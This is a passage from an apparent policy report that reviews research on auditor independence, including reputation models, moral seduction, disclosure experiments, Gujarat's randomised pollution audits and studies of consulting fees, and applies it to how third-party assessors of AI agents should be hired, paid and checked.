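DeAngelo did not conclude that auditors are bound to give in. An auditor caught helping one client may lose the others, so its surplus from those other clients serves as what Simunic and Stein call a "collateral bond" against cheating. Large firms have more to lose, and DeAngelo expected them to be more independent. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez put the idea into a formula. If *q* is the quasi-rent from one client and *p* is the chance of a scandal, a calculating auditor gives in to client *x* when

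*q*ₓ > *p* × (the sum of *q* over all other clients)

This is a special case of the decision rule, in which the client is certain to dismiss an auditor who refuses it and the auditor loses every other client after a scandal.

Arruñada used this reasoning to defend consulting. In the example above, the $10m cost of discovery is roughly what the firm would lose if 16 other assessment-only clients left. If all 16 bought the same advisory work as the deployer, the rents at risk would rise to about $41m, and a 5% chance of losing them would cost about $2m. That exceeds $1.27m, so the firm would report the fault. By this logic, advisory work is dangerous when one client buys far more of it than the rest. Arruñada therefore preferred a rule that audit firms disclose how concentrated their income is, rather than a ban on consulting. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) again treats diversified income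 as the key to private incentives for good audits.

He also cited a study of 610 legal claims against auditors, of which only three alleged that consulting had impaired independence. Claims against the six largest firms had halved between 1990 and 1996 while their consulting fees doubled. This evidence is weak because lawsuits cover only the failures that someone discovered and could afford to pursue, and because suing auditors became harder during those years.

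The argument also depends on clients leaving their auditor after a scandal. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez list 13 companies that collapsed or had scandals, including Carillion, Toshiba and Petrobras, all audited by one or more of today's four largest audit firms. They argue that those firms would have lost many clients if reputation worked as well in practice as in theory. They also doubt that loss of reputation alone has ever put a large audit firm out of business, since legal penalties played a part in each case they examined.

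Individual partners make an audit firm's decisions, and their incentives can differ from the firm's. Coffee described Andersen's Houston office as close to a one-client practice. The partners there benefited from keeping Enron happy, while the whole firm bore the risk. Many later found other jobs. If, in the invented example, the partner in charge personally loses a fifth of any profit lost on the client but only a fiftieth of any penalty on the firm, then without any advisory work, honesty costs the partner about $63,000 on average and concealment costs $10,000. The partner would therefore conceal a fault that the firm as a whole would do better to report.

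Two years before Enron collapsed, Arruñada expected audit firms to keep partners from favoring their own clients by paying them mainly for the firm's wider results and the quality of their work. Firms that assess AI agents could be even more exposed to pressure from clients. A young company with only three deployers as clients would have little other income to lose by favoring one of them, however it paid its partners.

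### Moral seduction

In the economic models, people who conceal something know they are doing it. Moore and colleagues think such deliberate corruption is the exception. They propose an alternative they call moral seduction, in which pressure to slant a conclusion builds up gradually and most professionals do not notice its effect on them. They draw on psychological research to identify several ways this can happen.

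People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. They also accept a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves. Auditors are in that position, since managers draw up the accounts and the auditor decides whether to object. Having to justify a decision to a client whose wishes are obvious can increase the bias, because people look for reasons to go along with the client.

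Moore and colleagues suggest how small concessions might accumulate over four years:

1. The auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass.
2. The client goes slightly further. Objecting would cast doubt on last year's decision, so the auditor ignores it.
3. The auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix the problem before the next audit.
4. Auditor and client work together to hide what they have done.

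An assessor of AI agents might go through these stages much faster, because a deployer may change its agent every few weeks and each new certificate would give the assessor another past decision to defend.

Penalties are less effective under this theory because an assessor who sees nothing wrong has no reason to weigh the chance of discovery. Even those who sense a problem may discount the penalty, because it is uncertain and may be years away, while honesty brings an immediate loss of income and standing. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people often risk a larger loss to avoid a certain smaller one. The decision rule, which multiplies the probability of each loss by its size, would then underestimate how often assessors conceal problems.

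The theory also changes what counts as evidence of bias. At hearings in 2000, SEC officials looked for a memo or email proving that consulting had corrupted an audit. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body, told them, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Moore and colleagues think he could have been sincere and still wrong. They compare the search for a single corrupted audit to trying to prove that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

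This makes the theory hard to test with individual cases, because neither honest auditors nor unconsciously biased ones would be likely to leave incriminating documents. In the Enron case, Andersen's senior partners knew of the finance chief's conflicts when they decided to keep the client, so their decision looks at least partly calculated. The four-year sequence is a hypothesis, and much of the research behind it comes from settings outside auditing.

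Moore and colleagues propose remedies meant to change how assessors think before they reach a verdict. They want auditors to answer to expert colleagues inside the firm whose opinions they respect but cannot easily predict, and they want the law to protect such reviewers. Andersen had a group like this, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron. Moore and colleagues also favour changing the audit firm on a fixed schedule, so that a new firm with no past decisions to defend examines the accounts.

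### Competence and in-house teams

The decision rule applies only once the assessor has found a fault. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality more broadly, as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. An independent assessor can therefore still be of little use if it finds few faults. Suppose an outsider finds 40% of an agent's serious faults and reports them all, while a consultancy that knows the system finds 70% and reports 70% of those. The consultancy then reports more of the serious faults overall, 49% compared with the outsider's 40%.

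The consultancy loses its advantage if it misses the most important faults, such as the refund agent's weakness against many small claims. The decision rule cannot represent this failure, because a consultancy that misses a fault has no bad finding to conceal.

The rule also needs adjusting for the deployer's own test team, which earns no fees. Its members depend on one employer for their jobs, bonuses and promotions, and they have no other clients to lose by giving in to that employer. If someone discovers that they concealed a fault, the deployer is likely to bear most of the consequences.

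In-house testers also have earlier decisions to defend. An engineer who approved the refund limit in spring would have to admit a mistake to reject it in autumn, even if her pay does not depend on the answer. Moral seduction theory predicts bias here, while the decision rule predicts it only if admitting the mistake would damage her career. It would help to have someone who took no part in the original decision review the limit.

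### Predictions that separate the theories

It is hard to tell from statistics on fees which theory is right because, according to the meta-analysis, both predict that auditors will give in to a client more often when consulting work for that client is profitable. Experimenters can tell the theories apart by setting the penalty, paying participants for accuracy and asking for their private opinions.

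| What the experimenter varies or measures | If assessors calculate | If moral seduction is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or size of the penalty | Concealment stops once the expected penalty exceeds the gain | Behaviour changes much less, especially if the penalty is distant |
| Private opinion, with a reward for accuracy | Assessors know the truth and slant only their report | Their private opinion is biased too |
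| No money at stake, but a tie to one side or an earlier decision to defend | No bias | Bias remains |
| How clear the evidence is | Ambiguity matters only if it makes discovery less likely | Bias is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous |
| Approving someone else's figure or producing one's own | No difference if the stakes are the same | Assessors are more lenient towards someone else's figure |
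| Length of the relationship | Bias shrinks as fewer profitable years remain | Bias grows as past concessions accumulate |

Both theories could be right about the same person at different times. In the four-year sequence, an auditor sincerely misjudges a borderline case at first and is knowingly covering up by the end. A strong penalty might have little effect on that auditor in the first year but deter them in the fourth.

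## Experiments on who hires and pays the auditor

An experimenter can give two groups of assessors the same accounts and change only who hired them. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, with small stakes and often with students. The main exception was in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors of several hundred factories.

### Auditors judging unclear cases

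*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on the idea behind moral seduction, that biased assessors believe their own verdicts. The first used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, who on average were 29 years old and had five years of auditing experience. Nine later asked the researchers to leave out their answers.

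Each auditor read five short cases on which American accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as whether to record revenue now or later, or whether to treat a cost as an asset or an expense. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The rest read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in the company. For each case, they decided whether the company's proposed accounting followed the rules, and they gave the figure they thought was right.

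Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = .037). Each auditor reviewed five cases, so the gap amounts to one extra approval for every two or three auditors.

The auditors working for the company also proposed more flattering figures of their own, but the reported p-value of .081 is above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. The reported test statistic implies a p-value of about .046, so one of the two numbers must be a misprint. Moral seduction theory predicts that auditors will be more lenient when approving someone else's figure than when producing their own. The two results lean that way, but Moore and colleagues did not test whether the two effects differed in size. Asking auditors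 for their own figure first made no significant difference to their approvals.

The effect is small, and the cases were hypothetical. No auditor had a client to meet or a fee to lose, so a real conflict of interest could have a stronger effect. The participants may also have been unusually wary. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen after Andersen's conviction. Several worried that Andersen's fate would reflect badly on them. They rejected nearly three-quarters of the proposed accounting, which the researchers had designed to push the limits of accepted practice, whereas auditors in practice approve the great majority of accounts. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the gap could come from leniency towards the company, extra severity on the investor's behalf, or both.

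### Private judgments paid for accuracy

The other two experiments tested whether people with a partisan role can set it aside when accuracy pays. Each involved 112 people, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, who worked in groups of four. One person was the buyer of a company called E-Settle, one was the seller, and each had an agent. The procedure ran as follows:

1. All four people read the same information about E-Settle.
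2. The buyer and the seller each put a value on the company. Their agents then endorsed that value or suggested changes, and recommended limits for the price.
3. The buyer and seller used these reports to negotiate a sale.
4. Each agent also gave the experimenters a confidential valuation and was asked to make it as impartial as possible. An agent whose figure came within $3 million of the experts' earned an extra $3. The experts, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued E-Settle at $14 million.

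The second experiment varied the agents' pay. One group received a flat $9. Another received $3 plus a payment that rose as their client got a better price. A third received $3 plus up to $10 of "future business", which the client could award or withhold after the negotiation. The third group's position resembles that of an auditor who hopes to keep a client.

The sellers' agents confidentially valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both groups had read the same material and would have earned more for accurate valuations. How the agents were paid made no significant difference. Even those on a flat fee, who gained nothing from their client's success, gave valuations that favoured the client.

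Money influenced what agents told their clients. Agents hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation outright only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for other agents. When agents hoping for future business suggested revisions, two-thirds of those revisions pushed the client towards a more extreme figure, so their lower endorsement rate was not a sign of independence.

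The third experiment paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how close agents were to their clients. Some never met the client, some sat beside the client but only exchanged papers, and some first spent a few minutes chatting with the client about their home towns and hobbies. The confidential valuations again differed sharply, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .11).

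Each experiment had 56 agents across six groups, so it could detect only large effects of pay or closeness. The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence that neither matters. The effect of simply being on one side is much better established, since it appeared strongly in both experiments.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

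These results support the moral seduction theory, because a purely calculating agent would have slanted the public report and then given an honest private figure. What they imply about auditors is limited, because the reward for accuracy was only $3 and the agents had begun as open advocates for one side, which an auditor is not supposed to be. Moore and colleagues suggest that when people who have argued for a client later try to be neutral, the arguments they made come to mind more easily.

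The buyers and sellers in the third experiment also gave private valuations, and were paid for accuracy. Sellers' valuations averaged $18.4 million and buyers' averaged $11.0 million, a wider gap than between their agents' valuations. Of everyone in these experiments, the buyers and sellers most resemble a deployer's own team, because they had a direct stake and had already taken a public position. But they were not reviewing their own work, so the comparison provides little evidence about self-review.

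### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

The laboratory experiment in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* separated choosing an auditor from paying one. Social audits check whether a supplier behaves responsibly, and the auditors in the experiment had to judge this from imperfect evidence. They were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence pointed to bad practices, but not when the supplier had only paid them.

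The chosen auditors were no more likely to believe that the supplier behaved well. The researchers therefore found no evidence that self-deception caused the leniency. They suggest reciprocity instead, with auditors returning a favour to the supplier that had picked them. This conflicts with the E-Settle results, in which private beliefs were biased too. The results may differ because the E-Settle agents had pages of information to build a case from, while the social auditors interpreted signals that left less room for argument. If so, self-deception is more likely when an assessor judges whether an AI agent's safeguards are adequate than when it counts the agent's wrong refunds.

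In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) moved the power to hire and fire auditors from managers to investors in a laboratory market, and auditors then violated independence less often.

Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, ran laboratory markets in which either a manager or an independent body hired the auditor, and told some auditors explicitly that they were working on the investors' behalf. Replacing accountability to managers with accountability to investors significantly raised audit quality, even though the independent body picked auditors at random and a good auditor could not win more work. Quality rose further when the selection also took account of each auditor's accuracy. These gains reflect both a new hirer and a reminder of whom the auditor serves, so they do not establish how much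 either would achieve alone.

Together these studies suggest that who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays. The retailer might safely pay for the refund agent's assessment if the insurer chose the assessor. That inference depends heavily on one experiment, and a laboratory task leaves out the possibility that a paying retailer could delay payment or dispute the bill.

### Disclosing the conflict

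Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than changing who hires the auditor. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) point out in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* that rules on auditor independence are based on the assumption that auditors who disclose a possible conflict will be less biased. The best-known experiment on the subject found that disclosure increased bias.

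Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Each estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received written advice from another student, who had examined it closely. The estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators with these advisers saw a bold note about the adviser's pay directly under the advice.

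The averages below come from Cain's doctoral dissertation, which reports the experiment in full. The experiment involved 147 students and six jars worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
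| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 higher, but estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more. Their errors grew significantly and their pay fell, though the drop in pay was just short of statistical significance (p = .052). Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount the advice. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing.

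The advisers' private estimates, for which they could earn a bonus, did not differ significantly between the groups. Most advisers therefore seem to have known they were exaggerating, as the economic theory of bias would predict. Students tended to undervalue the jars, however, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. Cain also compared the guesses with the private estimates of the advisers who were paid for accuracy, and disclosure still made the estimators worse off.

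Later experiments were more favourable to disclosure. Schmidt and Koch reproduced the harmful effect in a laboratory study of auditors' reports, but found that it weakened as participants gained experience and that disclosure then reduced bias.

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let the people receiving advice opt out or punish the adviser. They paired 202 students as investors and advisers. Each investor had 100 points and chose how many to invest in an asset whose value was a hidden number between 1 and 100. Investors doubled their stake if they guessed the number to within 10, and otherwise lost half of it. The adviser knew the number was between 26 and 50, so unbiased advice was 38. But if the investor took part, the adviser earned more when the investor's guess was higher.

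Some investors could commit in advance to punishing bad advice. If an investor had committed and the investment lost money, the investor paid 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the advice was more than 10 away from the true number. The table gives the average distance between the advice and 38.

| | No punishment possible | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict not disclosed | 20 | 20 |
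| Conflict disclosed | 15 | 10 |

Advice was significantly less biased when the conflict was disclosed and investors could punish than in the other three groups combined (p = .04). Investors' guesses also improved. The threat of punishment seems to have been enough, since only 15% of investors in that group chose to punish. Disclosure also led some investors not to invest. When punishment was impossible, 22% of those who knew of the conflict refused, compared with none when it was hidden.

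The drop from 15 to 10 is small compared with the variation among advisers and, judging by the published averages and spreads, could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports combining disclosure with punishment over using neither, but it does not establish how much punishment adds to disclosure.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object more broadly to favourable experiments of this kind, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Church and Kuang's advisers knew the range, so a figure of 70 could hardly be an honest mistake. The fine for bad advice was also certain once the investor had committed to it and lost money. An assessor who overlooks a weakness in an AI agent, however, can plausibly say that the test was difficult.

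Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure draws advisers' attention to whichever norm they perceive, so it can reduce bias if they think the norm is to put clients first and increase it if they think the norm is to put themselves first. Auditors have a long-established duty to the people who rely on their reports, but technology consultants who certify agents may feel that their main duty is to the company that hired them.

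Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that people can trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would hurt the adviser's interests. A professional insurer can resist that pressure more easily than a patient facing a doctor, and it can decline to insure the refund agent. If the consultancy disclosed that it had set the £100 limit, the insurer would know to be careful, but it still wouldn't know which kinds of fraud the consultants had failed to test.

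### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many factories in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The court that set up the system had included several safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw an inaccurate auditor's certification and cancel its other reports.

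The system still worked badly. An official at the regulator recalled having a "gut feeling" that some auditors were holding back, but no proof, according to a Harvard teaching case (HKS Case Program, 2016). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

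Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept the old arrangement. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
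- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. These colleges did not compete for the same audits.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

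Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control factories, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent readings in both groups.

### False readings and real emissions

The clearest signs of fabrication came from readings of suspended particles in chimney gases. In the control group, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

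Under the new system, that share was about 23 percentage points lower, a fall of roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, auditors still reported 39% of factories as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in 2009, and 15 did in 2010. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. The difference therefore cannot come from better auditors joining the scheme, or from extra income making firms more honest in general. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' reports directly with the colleges' readings, which covered fewer factories. The estimated improvement was similar in size but less certain (p = .12).

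Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, a moderate difference. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely high readings in the control group contributed to the estimate, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

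The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because only the worst polluters faced much risk of a penalty if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

### Which changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The changes affected both sides of the economic decision rule. Auditors had less to lose by reporting honestly, because factories could no longer dismiss them, and the repeat visits made false readings more likely to be discovered.

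Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If nobody checked auditors' work, they could take higher pay without doing more. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than the cost of testing, they would be unable to do the job properly.

There is some evidence on individual parts of the new system, but it does not come from random assignment. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while reports in the control group stayed flat. The 80% fall in false reports was measured at the end of the second year, so it includes any effect of the bonus. Auditors in the control group also seem to have become more accurate after a surprise visit to one of their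 factories.

Increasing government inspections achieved less than changing how auditors were hired and paid. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results from a separate trial that raised the number of inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

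The old safeguards of certification, workload limits and a three-year limit on auditor-factory relationships did not produce honest reports while factories could still choose among auditors who competed for their business. The three-year limit may still have had some effect, since the researchers had no comparison group without it. But a factory whose auditor had to leave could choose another lenient one.

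The experiment is strong evidence that incentives can change auditors' behaviour, but it does not rule out moral seduction, because the new system also broke the personal tie between factory and auditor, which psychologists regard as a source of unconscious bias. Still, the theory fits these auditors less well than it fits the accountants who had to interpret unclear rules, because an auditor who makes up a reading knows that it is false.

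### Adoption by the regulator

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit rules in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, the revised scheme allocates auditors at random, sets their fee in advance and includes rechecks by academic experts. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong, also credits the experiment with the reform.

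The adoption shows that a government was willing to run such a system outside a research project, but not that the gains lasted. Duflo and colleagues measured only two years and warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimated that the experimental system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures tentative because they depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

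### Repeating a test of an AI agent

The rechecks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. Some tests of the refund agent would be as easy to repeat. Suppose an assessor certifies that the agent wrongly pays 1% of claims, but a second assessor reruns 200 randomly chosen test conversations and finds nine wrong payments. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding nine or more would be about 1 in 5,000, so the insurer would have good reason to doubt the certificate. The agent may respond differently each time, just as pollution varies from day to day, but a large enough sample allows for that.

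Searching for unknown weaknesses is harder to check this way. Suppose the agent has ten serious faults, and two honest assessors working independently each find four. On average, the second assessor will find 2.4 faults that the first missed. If the insurer treated every such difference as misconduct, it would punish honest work. A bonus for agreement would be worse, because both assessors could earn it by running only the obvious tests.

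Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that might suit these cases better. In a 2012 paper, the economist David Rahman proposed secretly changing what a monitor observes and seeing whether the monitor reports the change. The insurer could have a technician disable the £100 limit in a test copy of the refund agent, then see whether the assessor noticed. This would reveal carelessness or concealment about known kinds of fault, but not whether the assessor could find a kind of fraud that nobody had thought of.

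Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly on the day. The retailer could similarly tighten the agent's refund limit before a scheduled test. An unannounced recheck would make that harder, but only if the second assessor could access the live system without asking the retailer first.

Random assignment may be less practical for AI agents than for factories. Measuring a pollutant takes a standard procedure, while testing the refund agent requires knowledge of the retailer's products, policy and databases. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. A random draw would also occasionally assign a consultancy to assess safeguards it had built, particularly if few firms had the necessary skills, so whoever ran the draw would have to exclude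 such matches. Paying AI assessors from a common fund raises the further questions of who contributes and who controls the money.

Someone also has to act on an honest report. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution when they faced a real risk of closure, while factories slightly over the limit had little reason to change. The refund agent's insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover after a bad report. If nobody can penalize the deployer in this way, better incentives for the assessor might produce more accurate reports without making the agent any safer.

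Some tests of agents can't be repeated, even in principle. A trial with real customers during a sale depends on who contacts the retailer that week, and fraudsters who have seen the agent's responses may change their methods. Even a laboratory test can be rerun only if the retailer keeps the exact instructions, refund policy and tool connections that the first assessor tested, and the developer keeps the same version of the underlying model available.

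## Statistical studies of consulting fees and audit quality

Experiments can isolate a conflict of interest, but the people in them usually have little money at stake. To measure how much consulting income affects real audits, researchers compare companies that bought many other services from their auditor with companies that bought few. Australian companies have published the fees for these services since 1971, British companies since 1991 and American companies since 2001. More than a hundred studies have produced only weak evidence that high consulting fees lead to worse audits, though there is stronger evidence that investors distrust audits when those fees are high.

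### Measuring the quality of an audit

Outsiders can't tell whether an auditor missed an error or kept quiet about it, so researchers rely on indirect measures of audit quality. The most common is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit not yet received in cash. If a furniture shop sells £1m of sofas on credit in December, it records the profit at once, although customers pay in spring. Managers can inflate profit by recording sales too early or by underestimating how many customers will never pay.

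Researchers therefore estimate what a company's accruals should be. The best-known model, which Jones published in 1991, uses sales growth and the amount of equipment the company owns:

accruals = a + b × change in sales + c × property, plant and equipment + abnormal accruals

Researchers divide every term by the company's total assets and estimate a, b and c from data on similar companies. They count any difference between the actual and predicted values as abnormal. Many studies use only the size of this difference and ignore whether it raised or lowered profit.

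| Stand-in | Why it might reveal a weak audit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | A lenient auditor lets managers adjust profit | Fast growth and long contracts also produce them, and most are legal |
| Just meeting analysts' profit forecasts | Managers may have nudged profit up to the target | Some companies reach it honestly, or by cutting spending, which an auditor cannot prevent |
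| Restatements | The auditor approved figures that the company later had to correct | Errors that nobody discovers |
| Going-concern warnings, which say a company may not survive | An auditor afraid of losing the client may hold back | A missing warning can also mean poor skill or an honest expectation of recovery |
| Investors' reaction to earnings | Share prices should move less on profit figures that investors distrust | Whether the distrust is justified |

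*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews 124 studies and discusses the weaknesses of each stand-in for audit quality. It cites a survey in which auditors and investors judged restatements the best public sign of a poor audit. Restatements are rare, however, so a study needs many companies to detect a difference. Restatements are also poorly suited to detecting self-review. If an auditor overlooks a flaw in a system its own firm designed, and nobody else notices it, the company never restates its accounts and the audit counts as good.

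Going-concern warnings come directly from the auditor, but researchers can interpret them only among companies in serious financial trouble. Many studies therefore look at companies that went bankrupt and check whether the auditor had warned about them a year earlier. This approach produces small samples and ignores the opposite mistake of warning about a company that survives.

### The dispute over managed earnings

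*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002), which influenced the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, used the first American fee disclosures. It examined companies outside the financial sector that reported their fees between February and June 2001. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* gives their number as 3,074. More than 95% of them bought other services from their auditor, whereas the SEC had believed that only about a quarter of audit clients did. These services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor, so Enron's 52% was ordinary.

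Companies with high fee ratios were more likely to meet analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by one cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. Moving a typical company from the lowest quarter of fee ratios to the highest raised its chance of meeting or just beating the forecast by 8%. Companies that bought more consulting also had larger abnormal accruals. They were no more likely to report a slight rise in profit over the previous year, another target managers may try to reach. Nelson's explanation was that investors at the time cared more about forecasts.

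Frankel and colleagues also found fewer signs of managed earnings where audit fees were higher. A company can have a high fee ratio because it pays little for its audit, so some of the apparent harm from consulting could come from less thorough audits.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew challenged these findings in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?* (2003), using a sample of almost the same size. They adjusted abnormal accruals for each company's financial performance, because very profitable and very unprofitable companies tend to have unusual accruals anyway. According to Quick and colleagues, high fee ratios were still associated with abnormal accruals that were larger in absolute size, whether they raised or lowered profit, but not with larger accruals that raised profit. Ashbaugh and colleagues also found no significant link between fees and whether companies met analysts'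 forecasts.

The direction matters because managers who put pressure on an auditor usually want higher profits. But they sometimes understate profit in a good year to save some for a bad one, so the remaining link with the size of accruals may still be harmful.

Other researchers changed the measure of fees, because the fee ratio doesn't show how much money is involved. *Further evidence on non-audit fees*, a study of large British companies, illustrates this with two clients. One pays its auditor $30,000, including $10,000 for other services, and the other pays $40m, including $10m for other services. The first has the higher ratio, 33% against 25%, but the auditor has far more money at stake with the second.

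Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client importance, nonaudit services, and abnormal accruals*, avoided this problem by dividing each client's fees by the audit firm's American revenue or by the estimated revenue of its local office. Neither measure was significantly linked to abnormal accruals. Larcker and Richardson, as described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners*, used more than 5,000 yearly observations from 2000 and 2001. They found larger abnormal accruals at companies with high fee ratios, but their other measures of a client's importance were associated with smaller ones. Reynolds, Deis and Francis found no effect of the fee ratio once they controlled for growth in a company's assets.

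The published record may be biased in either direction. Quick and colleagues warn that journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, which would exaggerate the harm. Jere Francis suspected the opposite bias in this case. He wrote in 2004 that the study by Frankel and colleagues had upset the accounting establishment, and that top journals, which do not usually publish replications or null results, had done so on this subject.

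American companies also had to disclose the share of consulting in their auditors' work from 1978 until the SEC dropped the requirement in 1982, and data from this period avoid some of the arguments about 2001. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2013), in *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, chose the period because fierce price competition and audit partners' control of consulting budgets should have made the danger greater. Yet they found that companies that bought more consulting were less likely to report suspiciously small earnings surprises. Reporting quality did not fall after disclosure ended, even at companies that had reported high consulting fees.

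### Combining 42 studies

The accounting researcher Ahsan Habib combined the results of 42 studies, with about 89,000 observations, in *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*. He converted each result into a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together. The conversion uses the study's t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty:

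correlation = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)

The degrees of freedom roughly equal the number of observations, so a study of 2,500 companies with a t-statistic of 2, just enough for conventional statistical significance, has a correlation of 0.04. Habib gave larger studies more weight and counted a correlation as positive when higher consulting fees went with worse reporting.

| Stand-in | Studies | Average correlation | 95% interval |
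|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 42 | 0.02 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Managed earnings | 14 | 0.011 | −0.001 to 0.022 |
| Audit opinions, mainly going-concern warnings | 14 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Prompt recognition of bad news | 3 | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.002 |
| Restatements | 3 | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 |
| Investors' and lenders' reactions | 8 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Habib treats the result for managed earnings as significant, but its interval includes zero. The average for restatements points towards less harm, but it comes from only three studies, one of which measured tax fees rather than all consulting fees.

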